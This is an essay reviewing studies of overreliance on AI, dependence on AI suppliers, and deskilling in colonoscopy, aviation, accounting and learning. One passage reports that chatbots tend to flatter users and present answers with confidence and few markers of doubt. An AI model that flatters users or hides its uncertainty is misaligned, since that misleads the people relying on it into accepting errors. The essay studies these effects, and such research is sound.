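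The same caution applies to other surveys. For *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) questioned 13 people at an industrial research laboratory, all of whom used language models at least daily. On average they rated their trust in AI's answers at only 3.6 out of 7 and their own habit of checking at 5.3, but these ratings can't show how often they actually checked. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a larger survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it and more than half reported mistakes at work from overreliance, which doesn't count mistakes they hadn't noticed.

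To find the others, researchers have to know where the errors are. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that planted plausible false information in a model's answers, logged what people did, and measured how much of the false information reached their finished work. This method doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty, but people may behave differently in a timed laboratory task than in their ordinary work.

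### Dependence without mistakes

Now suppose the analyst accepts every right answer from the AI and rejects every wrong one. She is not overrelying on it by the definition in the table, but she is still dependent on it if she can't produce an acceptable report without it.

An analyst could keep all her skill and still depend on AI because her manager now allows one hour for a job that takes four by hand. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note that most research on AI and thinking is short-term or correlational, and that it has not established a lasting decline once people lose access to the tool.

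The simplest objection to depending on AI is that services fail. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at the same time (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*). *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone from users in the United States. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) mentions problems with fifteen OpenAI services and complaints from users that Google's Gemini wasn't working either.

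The outage happened on a Thursday, and OpenAI soon marked its problem as resolved, so a report due on Friday could still have gone out on time. A few hours without AI matter much more when the work can't wait. Companies usually guard against this by having a second supplier, but one that used ChatGPT with Claude as its backup would have found both down.

Dependence also weakens a customer's position on price. If the analyst can still write the report by hand in four hours at £40 an hour, AI that cuts the job to one hour saves the company £120, and a supplier who charges more than that will lose the work. Once nobody can write the report by hand, that limit no longer applies, and the company may have to pay up to what the report is worth to it or what it would cost to train someone. Competition between suppliers may keep the price far below that, but the company now relies on that competition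 for protection.

A supplier can also change or withdraw the model. The analyst's perfect checking rests partly on knowing where this particular model tends to go wrong, and the next version may go wrong somewhere else. Her calibration therefore depends partly on the supplier, and a new version can suddenly make it worse.

Philosophers in the republican tradition would object even if the supplier never used this power. They hold that people are unfree when someone else could interfere with them at will, however benevolent that person is. The objection seems excessive for one weekly sales report, but it has more force if a whole profession can work only on terms set by a few companies.

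Everyone already depends on other people for almost everything. Few office workers could grow their own food, set a broken leg or generate electricity, and hardly anyone thinks they ought to learn. Specialisation makes people dependent on each other, but it also makes them much better off, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks dependence is bad in itself.

However, people accept those other kinds of dependence under fairly demanding conditions. Food comes from many farms, so one bad harvest doesn't empty the shops. Doctors need a licence, and patients can sue them for negligence. Many governments regulate what electricity companies may charge, and hospitals keep generators because the grid sometimes fails. A patient doesn't need to know medicine because the doctor does. If every company hands its sales analysis to AI and stops training analysts, there may be no one with that expertise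 to turn to.

Some of these conditions could be met for AI too. Customers can negotiate contracts that guarantee notice before a model changes, governments can regulate suppliers, and a company can run a model on its own computers, where no supplier can withdraw it. With these protections, depending on AI might be no worse for most people than depending on the power grid.

Dependence is still a concern for the people whom everyone else falls back on. A hospital's generator lets a surgeon keep operating in a power cut, but it is little use if the surgeon can't operate without an AI service that has also gone down. The analyst's company can survive a missed report, but it would be sensible to keep at least one person who could write it without AI.

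### Who is to blame for overreliance

The analyst is clearly at fault if she had an hour to read the report, knew that AI makes mistakes, could have spotted this one, and signed it without looking because she wanted to leave early. The managers were counting on her to check it. The case against her is weaker if any of these facts is missing.

Several of Lee and colleagues' respondents were in that weaker position. A sales representative said, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job," and so had little time to think about what AI produced. Most of the blame for that belongs to whoever set the quota. It is also unfair to blame people for missing errors they didn't know enough to spot, though they could have asked a colleague or avoided using the answer for anything important. Another respondent, who wrote marketing pages with ChatGPT, left the checking to others on the team.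 That is fine, provided they know that nobody has checked the text before them.

The design of an AI system affects how likely people are to check its answers. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, contrast chatbots with search engines, which return a list of sources for the user to compare. A chatbot typically gives one answer that looks complete, and rarely signals that the answer is open to dispute, so anyone who wants to challenge it has to do extra work. Shaw, quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), says AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that models tend to flatter users, and that people are more likely to treat an answer as definitive when it matches what they already believe.

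This counts against designers because they have an alternative. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI's answers against a document. Showing people either the relevant passages or an explanation written by a model made checking more efficient without making it less accurate. But people relied on AI more with the explanations than with the document alone, and missed errors as a result. With the passages, they relied on it less. A designer who knows this and chooses explanations because users trust them more is partly responsible for the errors those users miss.

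Designers can fairly reply that people want quick answers. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research in which features that forced people to think reduced overreliance, but users rated them below interfaces that let them act quickly. The same paper tested a tool for reviewing research literature that made users stop and confirm the AI's work at set points. Even so, 22 of its 63 users reported high trust in the tool's summaries without further checking. Making people click a button doesn't ensure that they pay attention, and a tool that asked the analyst about every figure would use up the time it was supposed to save.

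That defence would be more convincing if suppliers had more to gain from careful users. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the documentation of leading AI models from 2022 to 2025 and found little about deskilling or addiction. At the top AI conferences in 2025, 10 of 18,000 papers dealt with such threats to thinking and mental health. Their keyword search probably missed some work, and much research on overreliance appears at other conferences, including the survey by Lee and colleagues. But their explanation, that AI companies have no apparent financial reason to encourage people to use their products less, is plausible.

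One person's carelessness doesn't excuse another's, so the user, the supplier and the employer can all be at fault for the same error. What each should have done depends on what they knew and controlled. The supplier has the best evidence of how often its model is wrong, and decides whether the model's guesses look different from facts. The employer sets the deadline. An analyst using the model knows what her managers will do with the report. The fault is mostly hers if she alone skims it. But if every analyst in the company skims because they all have five minutes and the guesses look exactly like facts, reprimanding her won't prevent the next mistake.

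## How skilled people and organisations lose a skill they stop using

Suppose that for three years the analyst spends a full hour carefully reading each of the AI's reports. She could still approve a wrong explanation, because reading explanations doesn't give her practice in finding them, and by then she may have forgotten how to work out why sales fell in a region.

### What fades without practice

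A skill combines knowing facts with knowing how to do something. The analyst knows that customers stock up before a price rise, but also which figures to pull first when a region's sales dip and which oddities to ignore. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction for accountants, who may know what it means to write off an asset without knowing how to do it. People find know-how hard to put into words, so they rarely write it down, and someone who has lost it usually can't look it up.

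How fast a skill fades depends partly on the skill. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 articles. People lost more the longer they went without practice, and more on mental tasks than on physical ones. This fits the common experience of still being able to ride a bicycle after ten years but not to solve a quadratic equation. People also tend to keep a skill longer if they kept practising it long after first getting it right, and they usually relearn it faster than they learned it. An experienced analyst who has stopped writing reports is therefore much better off than someone who never wrote one.

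A worse result doesn't prove that a skill has faded, though. Suppose AI is down one Friday and the analyst explains only six sales dips out of ten, when she used to explain eight. She may have forgotten how, but she may also look less carefully because she is used to AI pointing out the odd figures, or give up early because she resents spending four hours on something AI does in minutes. If the problem is attention or motivation, she might explain eight again as soon as she knows that AI is gone and the report matters, whereas if she has forgotten, she needs practice. A researcher could find out by taking the tool away, paying her for accuracy and testing her several times, but this is hard to arrange in a real workplace.

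### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well doctors find them is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

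*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared about three months before AI arrived with about three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the system.

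| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance.

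Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, took the study to show "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". That is a stronger claim than the researchers made. In a reply to letters about their paper, Budzyń and two co-authors said the study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that the field needs better studies to find out whether the effect is real.

They had good reason to be careful. The days with AI were chosen at random after it arrived, but nobody could randomise patients between the autumn before AI and the winter after it. The later patients were a little younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. But on 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine more people from their diagnostic waiting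 lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it. The people on those lists may have differed from the earlier patients in ways that age and sex don't capture.

The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how much they find. Zhou, who practises at Stanford, thinks that differences between the patients probably still distort the result (*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). She adds that the doctors' overall unaided detection rate of 25.7% was below the American target of 35%, so the findings may not apply to American doctors.

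Other measures did not clearly get worse. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, and the doctors found six cancers before AI and eight after. Margondai and colleagues report the criticism that these results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The criticism seems weak for adenomas per examination, because that count fell by about a fifth, as the detection rate did, and was only less precise. The advanced adenomas are better evidence against a serious loss, but they tend to be larger and easier to see, so a doctor who was losing skill would probably miss the small ones first.

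The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest drops. Part of this may be regression to the mean. A doctor who has an unusually good three months, partly through luck, will probably do worse in the next three even if nothing else changes.

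Even if the fall was real and AI caused it, it would not look much like forgetting, because these doctors had never stopped practising. They each did about 34 unaided examinations in the later period, compared with 42 in the earlier one. It is hard to believe that someone with decades of experience would forget in three months what an adenoma looks like while still searching for them without help every week.

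A lapse in attention or motivation is more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI's support. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov took this to mean that doctors start looking for AI's marks instead of polyps, the growths that include adenomas.

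Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to something else. A doctor who leaves the spotting to AI might take more care to view every fold of the bowel. They don't think this is harmful in itself, provided hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. This is plausible, but if the Polish doctors had used their attention better, one would expect some measure of detection to have improved, and none clearly did.

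When a doctor examines a patient without AI, forgetting what to look for and not concentrating have the same effect on the patient. The hospital needs to know which is the cause, because refresher courses won't help doctors who already know what to look for.

### Two studies that found no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to the right test, because they took AI away again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that they judged, during the examination, to be 5 millimetres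 or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors were detectably better or worse afterwards than before, though three of the experienced doctors ended up with lower rates and three with higher ones.

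This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, plausible rates after AI go as low as roughly 23%, which would be a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group also had well over a year of additional practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss. AI had no measurable benefit for the experienced doctors while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been averse to using it, and some found its sound signal disturbing, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill.

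Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any deskilling may disappear once the tool is gone. One would expect this from a lapse in attention. This explanation would also mean that a hospital that uses AI intermittently is worse placed than one that always or never uses it.

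In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors for much longer. From 2021 to 2023, a Japanese hospital had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running total of the doctors' results to see whether performance was rising or falling. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better at unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53 and says the study was not randomised.

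An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomed this as the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill doctors. "Robust" seems generous, because the study covered one hospital, included no beginners, and was run by a team that included developers of the AI system. The editorial acknowledges all of these limits. It also attributes the contrast with Poland partly to the fall there being concentrated among less experienced doctors, but this is wrong because every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced.

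Henry and East raised a different worry in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese doctors had found more of the most serious growths when they worked without AI, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in that group. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team gave the counts: 31 cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI, and 16 cancers and 72 high-grade adenomas with it. The percentages in the dispute, such as 4.6% against 3.0% for high-grade adenomas, appear to be shares of all the growths found, not of patients. Doctors using AI found many more small growths, so the serious ones made up a smaller share. The difference in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears when counted by patient.

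The difference in cancers remains, but these tumours averaged about two centimetres across, and the Japanese team doubts that AI much affected whether doctors saw them. They think the two groups of patients more likely differed in some way the matching missed. That is probably right, but it also weakens their result, because groups that differed in how many cancers they had may also have differed in how many adenomas they had.

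Smaller studies don't settle the question. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, but it used past records from only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses, classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

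None of the doctors in these studies stopped doing the work themselves. The Polish and Japanese doctors kept doing many examinations without AI. The Norwegian doctors used it for a whole phase of the trial, but they still steered the camera and looked at the screen. The studies therefore provide little evidence about an analyst who now only approves reports.

### How often the tool must be available

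Even if AI does make doctors worse without it, patients may still gain overall, as long as AI is there often enough. Call the unaided detection rate before AI *u*, the unaided rate after AI arrives *d*, and the rate with AI *a*. If AI is available for a share *f* of examinations, the average rate is:

*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *d*

Provided that *a* is higher than *d*, this is better than the old rate *u* when:

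*f* > (*u* − *d*) / (*a* − *d*)

The top of the fraction is what patients lose when AI is missing, and the bottom is what they gain when it is there. With the raw Polish figures, the result is 6.0 / 2.9, or about 2, so AI would have to be available for 200% of examinations, which is impossible. The result exceeds 100% because even permanent access to AI would leave patients worse off than before, at 25.3% compared with 28.4%.

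Suppose the doctors found adenomas in 34% of patients when they used AI. That figure is plausible, because a review of 44 randomised trials cited by Zhou found that AI raised detection by a factor of 1.21, and 28.4% multiplied by 1.21 is about 34%. The break-even share is then 6.0 / 11.6, or about 52%. The doctors used to find adenomas in 284 of every 1,000 patients. They would find them in 282 if they used AI for half of the patients, and in about 317 if they used it for 80%.

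However, the factor of 1.21 may not apply to the old rate. Budzyń and colleagues point out that in randomised trials, the doctors in the unaided group may already have become worse through using AI on other patients. If so, the trials compare *a* with *d*, not with *u*. Then *a* is only 22.4% times 1.21, or 27%, and again no amount of access is enough.

| Assumption | *u* | *d* | *a* | AI must be available for more than |
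|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Polish figures | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | 207% (impossible) |
| AI improves on the old unaided rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 34% | 52% |
| AI improves on the new unaided rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 27.1% | 128% (impossible) |
| AI helps and nobody loses skill | 28.4% | 28.4% | 34% | 0% |

The raw figures don't show which of these rows is right. The formula needs all three rates for the same kind of patient, but *u* comes from the patients of autumn 2021, while *d* and *a* come from the patients of the following winter. If the winter patients had fewer adenomas, the doctors might have found them in 22.4% of those patients even if AI had never been introduced. AI would then have added 2.9 points and caused no loss of skill. The size of the fall is also uncertain. With *a* at 34%, its plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points puts the break-even share between 22% and 65%.

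Detection rates also matter less to patients than cancers and deaths. Much of the increase in detection with AI comes from very small adenomas, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancers or deaths. Still, a hospital could measure the three rates in its own patients. It should keep recording how its doctors do without AI because, as the formula shows, it can't work out from the assisted rate alone how far detection would fall in an outage.

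### What supervisors of automation need to know

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote about the control of industrial plants, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable. They then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the operator's old job, because something has already gone wrong and automation has left the operator with little recent practice.

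Bainbridge also saw that the problem would get worse with time. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. A company can therefore automate a process, see it go well for ten years, and wrongly conclude that the arrangement works, when it has depended on skills that its newer staff never learned. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the fewest chances to practise.

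Bainbridge presented an argument rather than an experiment, and an airliner's cockpit is probably the best place to test it. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practised, could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

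Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying also did worse on these mental tasks. Pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills through supervision alone, and the analyst might keep hers by reading AI's reports actively. But Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they got used to automation, so they could not show how much skill anyone had lost. The pilots whose minds wandered may have been worse at these tasks all along.

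Margondai and colleagues treat aviation as the best-established model of how automation affects skill. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, since Budzyń and colleagues cite other research in which heavy automation did weaken pilots' manual flying. But if Casner's pattern is typical, and thinking skills fade more than manual ones, that is bad news for office work. A pilot who has lost some of the thinking skills can still hold the aircraft level, while an analyst, whose job is nearly all thinking, has few manual skills to fall back on.

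### An accounting firm without its software

The closest case to hers is a group of accountants who could no longer carry out one of their own processes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied their employer, a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 staff. For over a decade, specialised software had managed the firm's fixed assets, the things a company uses for years, such as vehicles and machines. Accountants spread each asset's cost over its life. If a van costs £30,000 and lasts five years, they record a cost of £6,000 a year, and if the company sells it early, they have to account for the remaining value. Thousands of assets and complicated tax rules make this difficult, and the software did nearly all of it.

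In 2015 the managers replaced the firm's accounting systems with a single one that did not automate this work. The accountants had to do the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet, and found they had lost some of the expertise they needed. The employees told the researchers that mistakes were likely. They had to relearn complex procedures while doing much more manual work.

The old software had been working, so the accountants had no errors to warn them. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same kind of loss, describes how the complacency that makes people check less also erodes their skill. People who assume that all is well do less to maintain their competence, and neither they nor their managers may notice the loss. One accountant said that with automation, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep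 origin of things."

The evidence comes from one firm and is mostly what people remembered. In the 2018 study, the researchers did 18 interviews with 16 people, beginning in late 2016, and only two of the accountants in the first round worked directly on fixed assets. Both were unhappy about losing the software, which may have affected what they said. Nobody had measured their skill before the software came in. The software also followed fixed rules and wasn't AI. Unlike the colonoscopy studies, though, the case shows what can happen when people hand over a whole process for ten years instead of getting help with part of it.

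An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything. If an accounting firm switches to software and one accountant in ten leaves each year, only about a third of those who did the work by hand are still there after ten years, and their replacements have learned to run the software instead. The written instructions for the manual process also go out of date as tax rules change, since nobody needs to update them. The firm's loss may be much harder to reverse than one person's, because a rusty accountant can relearn the process fairly quickly, but a firm needs someone who can still teach it.

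### Signing off work one could not do

Losing a skill that nobody needs any more, like long division, may do no harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues see a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. Accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare and, in extreme cases, can go to prison over them. An accountant whose software does everything still has that responsibility but may no longer be able to tell whether the report is right.

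When she signs a report, the people relying on her approval assume that someone competent has looked at it and would have objected to a serious mistake. If she couldn't have recognised the mistake, they have less protection than they think, even in years when every report is correct. It matters morally that the loss of skill is so easy to miss, because she can give them false assurance while sincerely believing that she can still check the work.

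The editors and football coaches in carlolc's essay show that people can sometimes judge what they couldn't produce. Some checks need very little of the original skill. An accountant can confirm that the yearly costs of the £30,000 van add up to £30,000 without knowing how to draw up the schedule. But they would also add up if the software wrongly assumed that the van will last ten years and recorded £3,000 a year. To catch that error, she has to know how long vans last and what the tax rules allow, and think to question the assumption. So a person who couldn't do the work may be unable to check some or all of it, depending on which errors are likely and whether they leave signs she can recognise.

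People don't always need to be able to do the work they approve. The head of a hospital can reasonably approve surgical plans without being a surgeon, because surgeons have examined them first. This fails when the last person with the skill has left and everyone assumes that somebody else still has it. If an analyst approves an AI's report because it looks sensible, and her managers accept it because she approved it, nobody has checked the report despite both approvals.

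Someone who suspects she is in this position can check by doing one report by hand and comparing it with the AI's. If she does badly, she should tell the people who rely on her, or have the work checked by someone who can do it. Her employer has a duty to her too. Separate management decisions took away the Finnish accountants' practice and their software. When a firm removes people's chances to practise a skill but still holds them responsible for using it, the firm is at least as much to blame as they are for a mistake that gets through. Some employers may need rules that require unaided practice.

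Surgery offers a hopeful precedent. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology can now deal with many of those complications.

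This is one surgeon's recollection, and it leaves out how patients fared in the years before the technology caught up. But it shows that losing a fallback skill stops being dangerous once the new method can also deal with its own failures. The analyst's company would need a second system that reliably catches the first one's wrong explanations. Until it has one, somebody who signs the reports needs to be able to explain a fall in sales without help.

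## How learners fail to gain a skill when AI does the practice

The analyst's successor, who starts next year, won't yet have the analyst's skill. If AI drafts her weekly reports from the start, they could be as good as the analyst's right away, and her managers couldn't tell from them whether she was learning the job.

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does a task at the moment, from learning, which is a lasting change in what that person can do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) applies this distinction to the usual records of AI use, which show people using skills they already have but not whether they are forming new ones. The paper argues that these records are a poor way to find out whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale, but doesn't claim that this is happening.

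Good performance during practice can even be a bad sign. Suppose two trainees each have to explain twenty past dips in sales. One reads AI's explanations and hands in nineteen good ones. The other works by hand, gets eleven right, and then sees the answers to the other nine. The second trainee had to decide which figures to look at, which is most of the skill, and to recall what she knew about prices and holidays, which makes it easier to recall next time. She also learned from her nine mistakes what she had misunderstood. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call such obstacles "desirable difficulties". Difficulties such as a spreadsheet that keeps crashing or a problem too hard for her to begin aren't desirable, because they teach her nothing about sales.

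Finding out which trainee learned more requires testing both without AI. Several experiments have done this with real learners.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The school places students in classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three ways to practise maths. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, and the students worked through practice problems, then sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones. Both practice and exam counted towards their grades.

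Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor built on the same model. Its prompt contained the correct solutions, students' common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer.

| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
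| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the exam, the students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% (5.4 points) lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor group scored about the same as the students without AI.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that exam scores were lower mainly because students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The chatbot also made many mistakes. When the researchers repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time. But its faulty reasoning hurt students mainly during practice. In the exam, they did not do detectably worse on the problems whose practice versions it had tended to get wrong in this way. A leading model of late 2026 would rarely get school maths wrong, so it would mislead students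 less during practice, but they could depend on it more for answers.

The guided tutor prevented the loss, but its students did no better in the exam than those with a textbook, even though they had done more than twice as well in practice. Unlike the chatbot, the tutor had the right answers and withheld them from students, so the trial can't show how much each difference contributed to preventing the loss.

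The students who used the chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam. The novices in Aouad and colleagues' model are in the same situation, since their output gives them no reason to think anything is missing.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning at work may behave differently from teenagers in a maths lesson. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which software developers had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several jobs at once. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who already used the programming language but had never used Trio, according to Anthropic, which published an account of the research and sells AI coding tools. They had 35 minutes to build two features. One group had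 an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other worked by hand. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer needs to check AI's work. The group that coded by hand made more errors, and the researchers suspect that this group learned by fixing them.

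Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| A few questions at first, then AI wrote the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| AI found and fixed the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Requests for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
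| AI wrote the code, then answered questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The engineers who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 65% instead of 39%. The extra time would be well worth it if the way they used AI caused the difference in scores. But the groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may be people who learn more with any tool, or with none. The overall gap between 50% with AI and 67% without it is much better evidence, because the engineers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

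An engineer who never needs Trio again loses little by not learning it, but one who will have to approve Trio code next month needs the knowledge the quiz tested.

### Giving up sooner

Practising with AI might also change how hard people try once the AI is gone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested for this in three randomised trials, recruiting 1,222 people online.

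In the first trial, people solved fraction problems as hard as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One group worked by hand. The other had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After twelve problems, the researchers took the AI away without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to do alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second trial also used fractions, and the third used reading practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

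| Last three problems | Solved with AI gone | Solved by the group without AI | Skipped with AI gone | Skipped by the group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second trial (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third trial (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first trial. They wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. But someone with AI could pass that test without knowing any fractions. This test and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI, but only 6 of the 191 in the group with it. The trial therefore probably compared a group without its weakest members to one that still included them.

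For the second trial, the researchers tested everyone on three easy fraction problems before AI appeared, and excluded about 12% of each group. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and took it away at the same point. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, so the flaw may well account for much of the first result. The difference in skipping was now small enough to be due to chance.

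Liu and colleagues then asked the people who had access to AI how they had used it. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the group without AI. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used AI, solved 89%.

People who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than people who had none, and AI can hardly be the reason. Those who declined help must have differed from the rest, or been lucky, even though the groups' scores on the three easy fractions had not differed detectably. People who asked for answers may have had less of whatever helped those who declined, so asking for answers may explain only part of their lower score.

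The reading trial was the smallest, with 168 people after exclusions, but it found a larger loss than the second fractions trial and a clear difference in skipping. These results make it less likely that the effect is limited to arithmetic.

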